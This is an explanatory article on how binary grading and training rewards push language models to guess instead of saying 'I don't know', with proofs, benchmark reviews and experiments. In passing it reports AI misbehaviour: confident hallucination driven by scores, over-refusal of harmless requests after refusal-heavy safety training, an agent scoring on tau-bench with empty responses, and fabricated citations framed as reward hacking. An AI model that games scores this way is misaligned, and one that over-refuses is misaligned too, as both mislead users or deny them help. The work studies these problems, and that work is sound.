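# Scoring and Training Incentives That Penalize AI Systems for Abstaining

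## What abstaining is and where scores act on it

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and then produces text in reply to a user. When a user asks it a factual question, it can answer or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Developers compare models on tests made up of such questions. Most of these tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct response and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Whether a model can ever score better by abstaining than by guessing depends on the scoring rule. The rule also matters in training, where developers use similar scores as rewards.

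Under binary grading, a model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Over a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 300 points and makes about 700 false statements, while one that always abstains earns no points. Guessing scores better even at much worse odds. OpenAI's post for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove the general case and report that the vast majority of the popular tests they examined use binary grading.

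### Not knowing and not being allowed

Abstention, in the narrow sense, is declining to give a specific answer because one is unsure. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example of a model that should be able to say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* but should abstain when asked who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The uncertainty can also come from an ambiguous question. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has more than one correct answer because more than one film has that title.

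Refusal is declining a request because the developer's rules class it as harmful or forbidden, whether or not the model could fulfil it. Itai and colleagues give the example of a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, which a model may well be able to write.

The literature does not distinguish abstention from refusal. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, which includes declining a lock-picking request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls both acts refusals. The distinction matters when designing a score because the two acts call for different remedies. An abstention should disappear once the model has learned the answer or looked it up, but a refusal should remain, and a penalty for factual errors does not affect it.

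It can be impossible to tell abstention from refusal in a transcript. Son and colleagues built requests on shared templates such as "How can I find the phone number for ...?" The reply "I can't provide that number" fits whether the name belongs to a fictional person, who has no number, or to a real private person, where the objection is privacy. Automatic graders can also miss the difference. Itai and colleagues used a second language model to decide whether a response was an abstention, with instructions taken from *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions. Those instructions count "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't say" as abstentions, along with responses that point out a problem in the question. Itai and colleagues used the same instructions for both the invented novel and the lock.

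There is some evidence that the overlap extends beyond wording to models' internal activity. Son and colleagues compared a model's activity on requests it should decline with its activity on near-identical requests it should answer, and computed the average shift separately for missing knowledge and for policy. In six small open models, the two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). A classifier trained to separate policy refusals from ordinary answers also identified knowledge-based abstentions with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge-based abstentions identified policy refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. When Itai and colleagues shifted a 4-billion-parameter model's activity along the direction for one kind of declining, the model also changed how often it declined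 for the other reasons. Training aimed at refusals could therefore plausibly change abstention too, though neither experiment tested models as large as companies' flagship models.

Deferral means passing a question or decision to a person or another system. For example, when software identifies a molecule from mass spectra with low confidence, the identification can go to an expert as a tentative candidate instead of being discarded (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026).

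### Measuring what a model does when unsure

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another said it was an investment fund, and the third said it was a kind of group purchase. All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

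Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and how often the model is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated at the 30% level if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The model in the opening example is calibrated at that level if it gets three in ten such questions right. Calibration alone does not make a model reliable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, has no calibration error.

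Two further measures describe a model that sometimes abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. With *C* correct answers and *E* errors on *N* questions, coverage is (*C* + *E*)/*N* and selective risk is *E*/(*C* + *E*). Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
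|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Selective risk | 57% | 79% |

The older o4-mini scores less than five points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but makes more than three times as many errors. GPT-5-mini is hardly cautious either, since more than half of the answers it attempts are wrong.

For any given way of estimating confidence, a stricter cut-off withholds some correct answers along with the errors, so reducing selective risk also reduces coverage. A better estimate can improve both. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On trivia questions, its coverage was 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and its selective risk was 14.5%, compared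 with 23.0%. On a second set of questions, the component beat the filter but scored below a policy of always abstaining, which has zero coverage and an undefined selective risk.

### Where a score enters a model's development

A language model contains a network of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Improvement has to be measured, so every stage of training uses some sort of score. The stages differ in what the score measures and in whether it assigns "I don't know" a value of its own.

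In pretraining, the model processes large amounts of text and learns to predict the next word. Its score is the probability it gave to the word that came next. OpenAI notes that no statements in this text are labeled true or false. Spelling errors disappear with more training because spelling follows patterns, but a birthday that appears in a single obituary can't be predicted that way. A model that continues "was born on" with a plausible date is doing what pretraining trains it to do. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention in pretraining.

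Next, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it to imitate good responses to example questions. Scores act indirectly here, through the choice of examples. In one recipe that Wen and colleagues describe, researchers grade a model's own responses, replace the wrong or uncertain ones with "I don't know", and train on the result, which makes the model abstain more. Other groups in the survey found that such training also makes models decline questions they should answer. Fine-tuning can also lead to the opposite error, because training on facts that were not in the pretraining data raises the risk of hallucination. The order of training can matter too. When Son and colleagues trained models on policy refusals first and knowledge limits afterwards, general ability and factual correctness dropped substantially, while the reverse order preserved both.

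Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error instead of imitation. The model produces several responses to a question, each receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. With a checkable reward, a program compares each response with a known answer. One common method, which Terven and colleagues use, subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. If a model responds eight times and produces two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", then under binary grading each correct answer gets +0.86, while the abstention and each wrong answer get −0.29. Training therefore makes "I don't know" less likely, with the same penalty as a wrong answer. If the grading also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the abstention rises to +0.43, so training makes it more likely, and each wrong answer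 falls to −0.71.

If none of the eight responses is correct, binary grading gives them all the same score of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore doesn't correct fabrication about things the model never gets right. An error penalty can change the model's behaviour. In a logic puzzle from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), wrong answers made up 62.5% of responses without a penalty and 4.7% with a penalty of 1. This is a single illustrative case, so the size of the drop should not be taken as typical.

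Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers collect human judgments of which of two responses is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its prediction as the reward, called a preference reward. The reward for "I don't know" then depends on the raters' choices, and nobody has to set it deliberately. This can lead to too little abstention or too much. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, cites earlier work in which models optimized for helpfulness abstained too rarely on unanswerable inputs. Wen and colleagues warn that models can abstain too much where the preference data favour abstention or the reward model overemphasizes safety.

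Finally, a developer has several candidate versions and must choose one to release. No weight changes at this point, yet the score still selects. If the two models in the SimpleQA comparison were candidates for the same release, accuracy would pick o4-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. The net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, would pick GPT-5-mini, at −4.8 against −56.2. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, makes the point about developers explicitly: without a penalty for wrong answers, the laboratories have an incentive to build models that attempt everything. Its own test shows how much the choice of measure matters among current systems. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, at 54. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest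 hallucination rate, at 4%. (That rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.)

### Two opposite failures

Under-deferral is answering or acting when one should have held back, and over-deferral is the reverse. A score can cause either, and a table of the four possible cases shows which. The "errors-only" column stands for any score that counts only mistakes.

| If the model answered, it would be | What it does | Result | Binary grading | Errors-only | Net score |
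|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Answers | Useful answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Abstains | Over-deferral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Answers | Under-deferral | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Abstains | Warranted abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Binary grading gives a wrong answer the same score as a warranted abstention. It doesn't penalize under-deferral, so a model scores best by answering everything. Errors-only scoring doesn't penalize over-deferral, because a correct answer earns no more than an abstention. A model that is 95% sure of an answer then scores better by abstaining, since answering loses 0.05 points on average and abstaining loses none. Ranking models by hallucination rate alone has the same flaw, since a model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero. Safety training that always rewards refusal also encourages over-deferral, in this case refusing harmless requests on policy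 grounds.

Both failures lower the net score. On the 30% question, answering now averages −0.4, so abstaining is better. At 70%, answering averages +0.4. The break-even point is 50%, and changing the penalty moves it.

An ordinary test records only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it cannot fill in this table. The two abstaining rows look the same in its results. One solution is to label questions in advance, as Itai and colleagues do. They report how often a model abstains on questions that call for it and, separately, how often it abstains on answerable ones. Both rates are necessary, since a model that always abstains scores 100% on the first.

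Another way is to make the model answer anyway. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models abstained on certain questions when the prompt offered "Unknown" as an option. When the researchers removed the option and asked again, average accuracy on those questions was about 66%, against 50% for random choice. The paper concludes that the abstentions reflected a bias rather than an inability to answer. The models clearly had some usable knowledge, but they still got about a third of the answers wrong, so whether abstaining was a mistake depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering these questions averages +0.32, and the models should have answered. If it loses three, answering averages −0.36, and abstaining was the better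 choice.

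## Checking whether an evaluation rewards guessing

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the points at stake, so anyone who knows an evaluation's grading rules can work out whether it rewards guessing. The check has three parts:

1. Find out what the grader awards for a correct answer, a wrong answer, "I don't know" and a hedged answer. If the grader is a program or another language model, run such responses through it, because the written rules may be incomplete.
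2. Compute the probability of being right above which answering earns more than abstaining.
3. See which figure the leaderboard or the developer reports first. Some graders record abstentions separately, but the published ranking uses only accuracy.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a correct answer earns *c* points, a wrong answer *w* and an abstention *a*. A model with probability *p* of being right averages *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* points by answering. This is more than *a* when

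*p* > (*a* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. Under binary grading, *a* and *w* are both zero, so *t* is zero and any chance of being right justifies an answer. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the error penalty, the formula becomes *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). The net score has *L* = 1, so its threshold is 50%.

On multiple-choice tests, a threshold above zero does not always make abstaining the better choice. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes for such tests, includes a traditional form of negative marking in which a wrong answer loses 1/(*N* − 1) points on a question with *N* options. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point and the threshold is 25%. A model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of being right, so it breaks even on average. If it can rule out one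 wrong option, its chance rises to a third and guessing earns 0.11 points on average. This scheme removes the average gain from blind guessing, but it never makes abstaining the better choice. Abstaining can be better only if the threshold is higher than 1/*N*.

Hedged answers need their own check because there are several kinds. OpenAI's preprint of the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the date is in October, the vague answer is true and the specific one is false, but a grader that accepts only an exact date gives both zero. Another useful check is to submit a correct answer and a wrong answer, each with and without a warning of doubt. If the warning changes neither score, the evaluation gives a model no reason to include it.

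Graders also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as judges sometimes mark long, incorrect responses as correct, even in mathematics. Suppose a judge passes one wrong answer in ten on a test that uses the net score. Wrong answers then average −0.8 points instead of −1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 50% to 44%. Under binary grading with the same judge, wrong answers average 0.1 points, while abstentions get zero.

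Agents carry out tasks instead of answering questions, so their equivalent of "I don't know" is often to ask the user a question. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) considers an agent whose instructions lack a required detail. Asking for the detail uses up turns and may leave the task unfinished, whereas a guess may earn full credit. The paper notes that AgentBench scores only outcomes and that GAIA scores only the final answer. It also describes an audit by Zhu and colleagues in which an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, another agent test, which was higher than GPT-4o's score. A designer who ran empty responses through the grader before publishing results would have found this.

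### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues state the general result as Observation 1: under any binary grader, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof makes the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many plausible responses.
- The grader gives each response either 0 or 1. Every abstention gets 0, and at least one response gets 1.
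- The test-taker knows the question, the possible responses and which of them count as abstentions, but not which answer is correct. The preprint adds that the test-taker knows the grading is binary.
- The best response is the one with the highest expected score, so the test-taker cares about nothing else.

The proof then takes five steps:

1. The test-taker does not know the answer key, so it assigns a probability to each key that might be the true one.
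2. Every possible key gives a point to at least one response. That response is not an abstention, since abstentions always get 0.
3. For each response that is not an abstention, take the probability that it is correct. These probabilities add up to at least 1. (They add up to more if some keys accept several responses.)
4. A finite list of numbers that adds up to at least 1 must contain a number above zero. If there are *n* such responses, at least one has a probability of 1/*n* or more.
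5. Under binary grading, a response's expected score is its probability of being correct. At least one answer therefore has an expected score above zero, while every abstention has an expected score of exactly zero.

The proof doesn't require the test-taker's beliefs to be accurate or calibrated. According to the preprint, web search doesn't change the result either, since binary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

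The guaranteed gain from guessing can be tiny, however. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded abstaining. It points out that on multiple-choice questions, a random guess beats abstaining even if the model knows nothing, but when the model has to write the answer itself, guessing raises the expected score only if the model does better than noise. With four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while a random string of text earns practically nothing.

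Some tests break the second assumption. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) includes questions whose listed correct answer is "I don't know", so abstaining earns the point. One such question describes two people fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. If a question has no correct answer and the grader gives every response zero, guessing and abstaining score the same. The last assumption is that the test-taker maximizes its score, and the proof does not establish that language models do this.

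### The review of ten benchmarks

To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them combine existing tests. The Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford, had five tests and the Open LLM Leaderboard had six, with three tests on both. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a test of their own. This gives ten benchmarks in all:

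| Benchmark | Leaderboard | Scoring method | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | HELM, Open LLM | Checks on whether the response follows instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Ten-point rubric | Partial |
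| BIG-Bench Hard | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Open LLM | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Software patch passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |

Nine of the ten evaluations use binary grading. IFEval is slightly less clear-cut. One of its prompts asks for a summary of more than 300 words without commas, and "I don't know" meets the comma requirement but not the length requirement. Kalai and colleagues accept that an abstention could conceivably pass one of IFEval's checks, but consider this unlikely.

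WildBench, the exception, uses real conversations with users, and a language model scores each response from 1 to 10. The rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" doesn't solve the user's problem, so it may get 4 points where an answer with invented facts gets 5. If a perfect answer gets 10, the threshold is (4 − 5)/(10 − 5), or −20%, so the model scores higher by answering than by abstaining even when it is certain to be wrong, which is a worse incentive than binary grading creates.

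This conclusion depends on how the judge applies the rubric. Kalai and colleagues argue from the rubric's wording and do not report scores for actual abstentions. If the judge gave a badly wrong answer 3 points and an abstention 4, the threshold would be 14%.

The multiple-choice tests in the table do not let a model abstain. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested models on questions whose correct option had been deleted, and told them that they could answer "none". Eleven models still chose a wrong option on between 12% and 97.5% of the questions, depending on the model. An ordinary accuracy score can't reveal this difference, because every question in an ordinary test has a correct option.

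The same paper shows how much informed guessing can raise a score. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test with four options per question, the researchers removed the passages. The eight models they list still scored between 48% and 67%, compared with 25% for random choice. Knowledge of the subject or of the test itself may account for some of this.

### Humanity's Last Exam and calibration error

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions and reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Models state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures how far that confidence is from their actual success rate. When Kalai and colleagues wrote, most models had a calibration error above 70%. Reporting calibration error might seem to penalize guessing.

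Calibration error does not measure how often a model hallucinates. If a model states 0% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and 100% when they are all right, even though it never hallucinates in the second case.

The stated confidence also doesn't affect the accuracy score. A model can earn points by guessing and keep its calibration error low by giving those guesses low confidence. This is more honest than guessing confidently, but the user still receives the false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers, particularly from users who ignore warnings.

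### When accuracy is the headline

SimpleQA's grader sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not answered, so its results can be used to calculate a score that penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues note that developers still often report accuracy as the main result, contrary to what the test's creators intended.

In their comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, accuracy puts o4-mini first, by 20.6% to 16.0%, despite its far higher error rate. They used a closed rubric, meaning that the questions did not say how errors and abstentions would count. (OpenAI's blog post gives somewhat different figures for this pair, which come from a separate run.)

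o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini only if the penalty for errors is close to zero. It has 4.6 percentage points more correct answers than GPT-5-mini and 56.0 points more wrong ones. The two models tie when the error penalty is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of just under 8%. GPT-5-mini leads at any higher penalty. The accuracy ranking is therefore right only for someone who would accept a dozen more wrong answers to get one more correct answer.

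Accuracy also doesn't show which model knows more. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a paper on training with error penalties, points out that the share of questions a model could get right lies between its accuracy and its accuracy plus its abstention rate. For o4-mini this range is narrow, from 20.6% to 23.2%, but for GPT-5-mini it runs from 16.0% to 79.2%. When the question included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

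The same paper took published results for four groups of models and subtracted a penalty for each error. Eight pairs of models swapped order at penalties below 2.3. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39% at a penalty of 0.834, which corresponds to a threshold of 45%. These reversals show that the choice of score can decide a ranking, but not how often it does.

### What developers and rankings reported in 2026

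Reporting has changed somewhat since the review. In 2025, according to a Stanford report quoted in the preprint, hallucination benchmarks had difficulty gaining adoption. By 2026, at least one major developer was publishing abstentions and a net score in its system cards, the documents that developers release with new models to describe their tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 divides responses on AA-Omniscience into correct, incorrect and abstained. Mythos 5.1 has a net score of 0.57 on the public part of the test, so this score is not comparable with those on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. It abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its accuracy is therefore higher, but its net score is slightly lower, with the difference within the margin of error.

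Anthropic mentions this result in the card's executive summary, under alignment. The capabilities summary table has no abstention rate or net score. It includes Humanity's Last Exam, on which accuracy without tools rose from 57.8% to 60.9%, and three newer variants of SWE-bench. A reader who uses that table to compare the two generations sees the gain in accuracy but not the extra wrong answers.

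*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an OpenAI system card from October, also lists hallucinations among its safety evaluations, along with performance in cases that users had flagged.

Research benchmarks for abstention report more detail. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, follows *AbstentionBench* in reporting recall, precision, F1 and accuracy. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, precision is the share of its abstentions that were warranted, and F1 combines the two. These figures depend on how reliably the judge detects abstentions, and the judge in this case had agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time.

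Public rankings have changed less. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) first reports Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations and puts Carbon one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, and then the net score on AA-Omniscience. Its headline calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate. Carbon led on net score, which also gives credit for correct answers.

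Different mixes of correct and wrong answers can produce the same net score. Carbon's score of 54 could come from 54% correct answers and no errors, or from 77% correct and 23% wrong. Publishing the abstention rate as well would let readers calculate both percentages and apply a different error penalty.

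## How much of hallucination the scoring explains

Kalai and colleagues make two separate claims about hallucination. The first is that a model pretrained to imitate text will produce some false statements even if everything in the text is true, and that test scores play no part in this. The second is that binary grading makes these falsehoods persist, because developers tune and choose models by scores that reward guessing. The first claim has a proof, under stated assumptions, and some experimental support. The second is harder to establish, since a model's reward, training data and instructions often change together.

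### Why pretraining produces false statements

The proof links writing valid text to the easier task of recognising it. A model that can't tell real birthdays from wrong ones will also write wrong ones. The link takes four steps:

1. Take all plausible outputs and divide them into valid ones and false ones. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text contains only valid outputs.
2. Set a classification test. Half of its items come from the training text and carry the label "valid". The other half are false outputs picked at random, with the label "error".
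3. Use the language model as the classifier. If there are *K* false outputs, accept an output as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/*K*, and reject it otherwise.
4. Compare the classifier's mistakes with the falsehoods that the model writes.

The comparison gives a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid outputs ÷ number of false outputs) − *δ*

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. A false output that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2*K*) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/*K*, more than twice as much. The classifier can also wrongly reject valid outputs, because the model gives each of them a low probability. If the model's low-probability outputs have the same total probability as they do in the training text, and valid outputs can account for only a little of it, false outputs must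 account for the rest.

For a question about someone's birthday, there are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so the second term is about half a percentage point. If the classifier gets 10% of its items wrong and *δ* is zero, the model's error rate is at least 19.5%.

*δ* is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to outputs above the 1/*K* line and the total in the training text. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero because, if the model gave those outputs too much or too little probability overall, scaling them all up or down would improve its next-word score. A small *δ* is a weak form of calibration. It means that the model produces those outputs about as often overall as the training text does, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right.

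The theorem allows for models that don't hallucinate. A model that responds to everything with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The bound permits this because the model's *δ* is large, since it writes "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model trained further to avoid hallucination should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Later training can therefore remove errors that pretraining produces, and whether it does depends partly on the reward.

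### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues model facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, by drawing each correct answer independently at random. They define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Their Theorem 3 shows that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a calibrated pretrained model gets at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

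The 20% is an estimate of how many questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. It is based on a method of Alan Turing's: if a fifth of the items in a sample occur only once, about a fifth of the next items should be new. The errors need not fall on the people whose birthdays appeared once, since the model may have memorized those dates.

The full bound subtracts 2/364 for birthdays, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples, and *δ* from the singleton rate. It holds with at least 99% probability. With a hundred million examples and a *δ* of zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher in this setting.

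The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. It doesn't explain why models often invent references. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, including publication lists and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their simpler example of a poor model predicts each word from the previous two. It can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of" because the pronoun that decides it is too far back, so it is wrong at least half the time across a matched pair of such sentences.

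Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026), tested Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theorem, which left out questions and abstentions. They varied how often each fact appeared in the training data and measured how many false facts the models produced. Their simplest models learned which word follows which from 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate can be lower than the share of once-seen facts without contradicting the theorem, because the theorem's lower bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with that share.

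They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with the share of once-seen facts ranging from 15.5% to 99.8%. Fewer once-seen facts again meant less hallucination. To test the role of calibration, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. This made the smallest model, T5-Small, overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. But in the two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8 to 10%.

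These experiments support the direction of the theorem's prediction, but Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality strictly, and the size of the effect varied with the type of model and data. The article lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of the two people who proved the theorem, so this is not a fully independent check. Still, the models hallucinated without any reward that favoured guessing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that, in practice, a developer can estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate by counting facts in the training data.

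### What happens when the reward changes

The most direct test of the second claim would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same algorithm, changing only the points for wrong answers and abstentions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this by varying the reward for "I don't know" in reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong responses without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This shows that a reward can change how often a model guesses, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from the rewards and tests their developers used.

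In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied the usual reward, binary grading. They used it to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

After training, all four models abstained less on three sets of unanswerable questions. On mathematics word problems with no valid answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The models' average abstention rates had little room to fall, since they were between 0 and 20% before training.

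Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each table cell gives the abstention rate after ordinary training, then the rate after training with the 10% mixture.

| Model | Human-written unanswerable mathematics | Unanswerable factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
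| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by a few points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, went from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the problems was unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from 55% to about 45%.

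The experiment changes the data along with the reward. A model that sees only solvable problems may learn that every problem has an answer, whatever the penalty for a mistake. Training on the same solvable problems with an error penalty would separate the effect of the reward from that of the data, but Song and colleagues didn't include this condition. On the solvable problems in their mixture, a wrong answer and an abstention both still earn zero, so the reward teaches a model to spot unanswerable questions more than to abstain when it is unsure.

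The 99% in the factual column could come from a blanket habit of abstaining on factual questions, though Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The results can't rule out such a habit because all five sets of answerable questions are mathematics.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports better abstention after training with a reward for correct answers, warranted abstentions and less redundant reasoning. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

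### Does reasoning training lower abstention?

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests the same idea on a wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, while others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. The main measure is recall, or how often the model abstains on these questions. A small language model judges each response, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

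Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from, even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, it became more accurate, but it abstained just as often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

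This comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than it may seem. Both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's solutions, so a reward could have affected them only through that model. Giving a model more time to reason doesn't change the reward either.

A second comparison in the same paper is more relevant. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training: imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, recall improved in most categories during the first two stages and fell in the third. But on questions with missing context, the sharp fall came in the imitation stage, possibly because the example responses included few such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also had no copy trained on the same third-stage problems with a different reward, so they could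 not isolate the reward's effect.

*KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, treats it as established that ordinary training with checkable rewards tends to increase confidence and reduce abstention. It cites 2025 work for this and does not repeat the stage-by-stage comparison.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, followed the same Tülu models and a third family, OLMo 2, from the pretrained version to the finished one. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, and here the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced. Naboulsi asked each model 900 questions about law, medicine and academic research, and checked whether the works it cited existed and supported its claims.

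On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated chance that a response contained a bad citation rose from 4.8% in the pretrained models to 56.7% in the finished ones. Most of the increase came in the imitation stage, after which the rate levelled off, so the stage with checkable rewards added little. Part of the increase arose because the models cited works more often. In OLMo 2, 5.3% of the pretrained model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the finished model's.

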